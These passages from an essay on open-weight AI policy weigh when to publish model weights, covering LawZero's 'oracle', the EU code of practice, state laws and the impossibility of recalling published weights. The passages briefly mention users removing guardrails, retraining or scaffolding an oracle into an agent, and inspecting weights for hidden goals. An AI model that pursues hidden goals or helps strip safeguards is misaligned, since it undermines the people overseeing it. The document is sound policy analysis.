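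Both sides have commercial interests, though these don't settle who is right. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic competes with open models that cost less than its own.

The two sides are partly talking about different models. Publishing a model that is no better than those already available lets researchers study it and gives attackers little. The argument for keeping weights private is much stronger when a model is clearly ahead of others in an ability criminals could use, because defenders may need months to fix the weaknesses it finds. A developer can keep such a model private until others have caught up, then publish it. Waiting wouldn't help with a danger that stays serious, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious.

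Publishing an oracle's weights would let outside researchers examine them for hidden goals, and hospitals could run the oracle without sending patients' data to anyone. But every user could also remove the guardrail, build a scaffold or retrain the model. LawZero could gain much of the benefit of outside examination without publishing the weights by letting selected researchers inspect them in a secure room.

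### When the weights are public

All the protections against theft depend on the weights being secret. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy and convert it into an agent within days, without bribing an employee or breaking into a server. The developer's security still matters for its next model, but it no longer limits what people can do with the published one.

Under the EU code, a company no longer has to protect a model's weights once it publishes them, and the three state laws mention only unreleased weights. Trade-secret law doesn't protect published weights either. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but a criminal will ignore it, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account.

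None of the three state laws forbids a developer from publishing its weights. The EU code comes closest to limiting this. A company that has signed the code can make a model with systemic risk available only after judging the risks acceptable, taking into account how it will release the model and whether the safeguards withstand fine-tuning. For an open-weight oracle, that should mean assuming someone will turn it into an agent. If the company can't show that the resulting risk is acceptable, the code requires it to reduce the risk before making the model available, for example by keeping the weights private.

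The company also has to get this judgement right the first time. If the risks later prove unacceptable, the code lists withdrawing or recalling the model among the possible responses. A company that runs the oracle on its own servers can withdraw it quickly, but one that has published the weights can delete them only from its own website, not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them.
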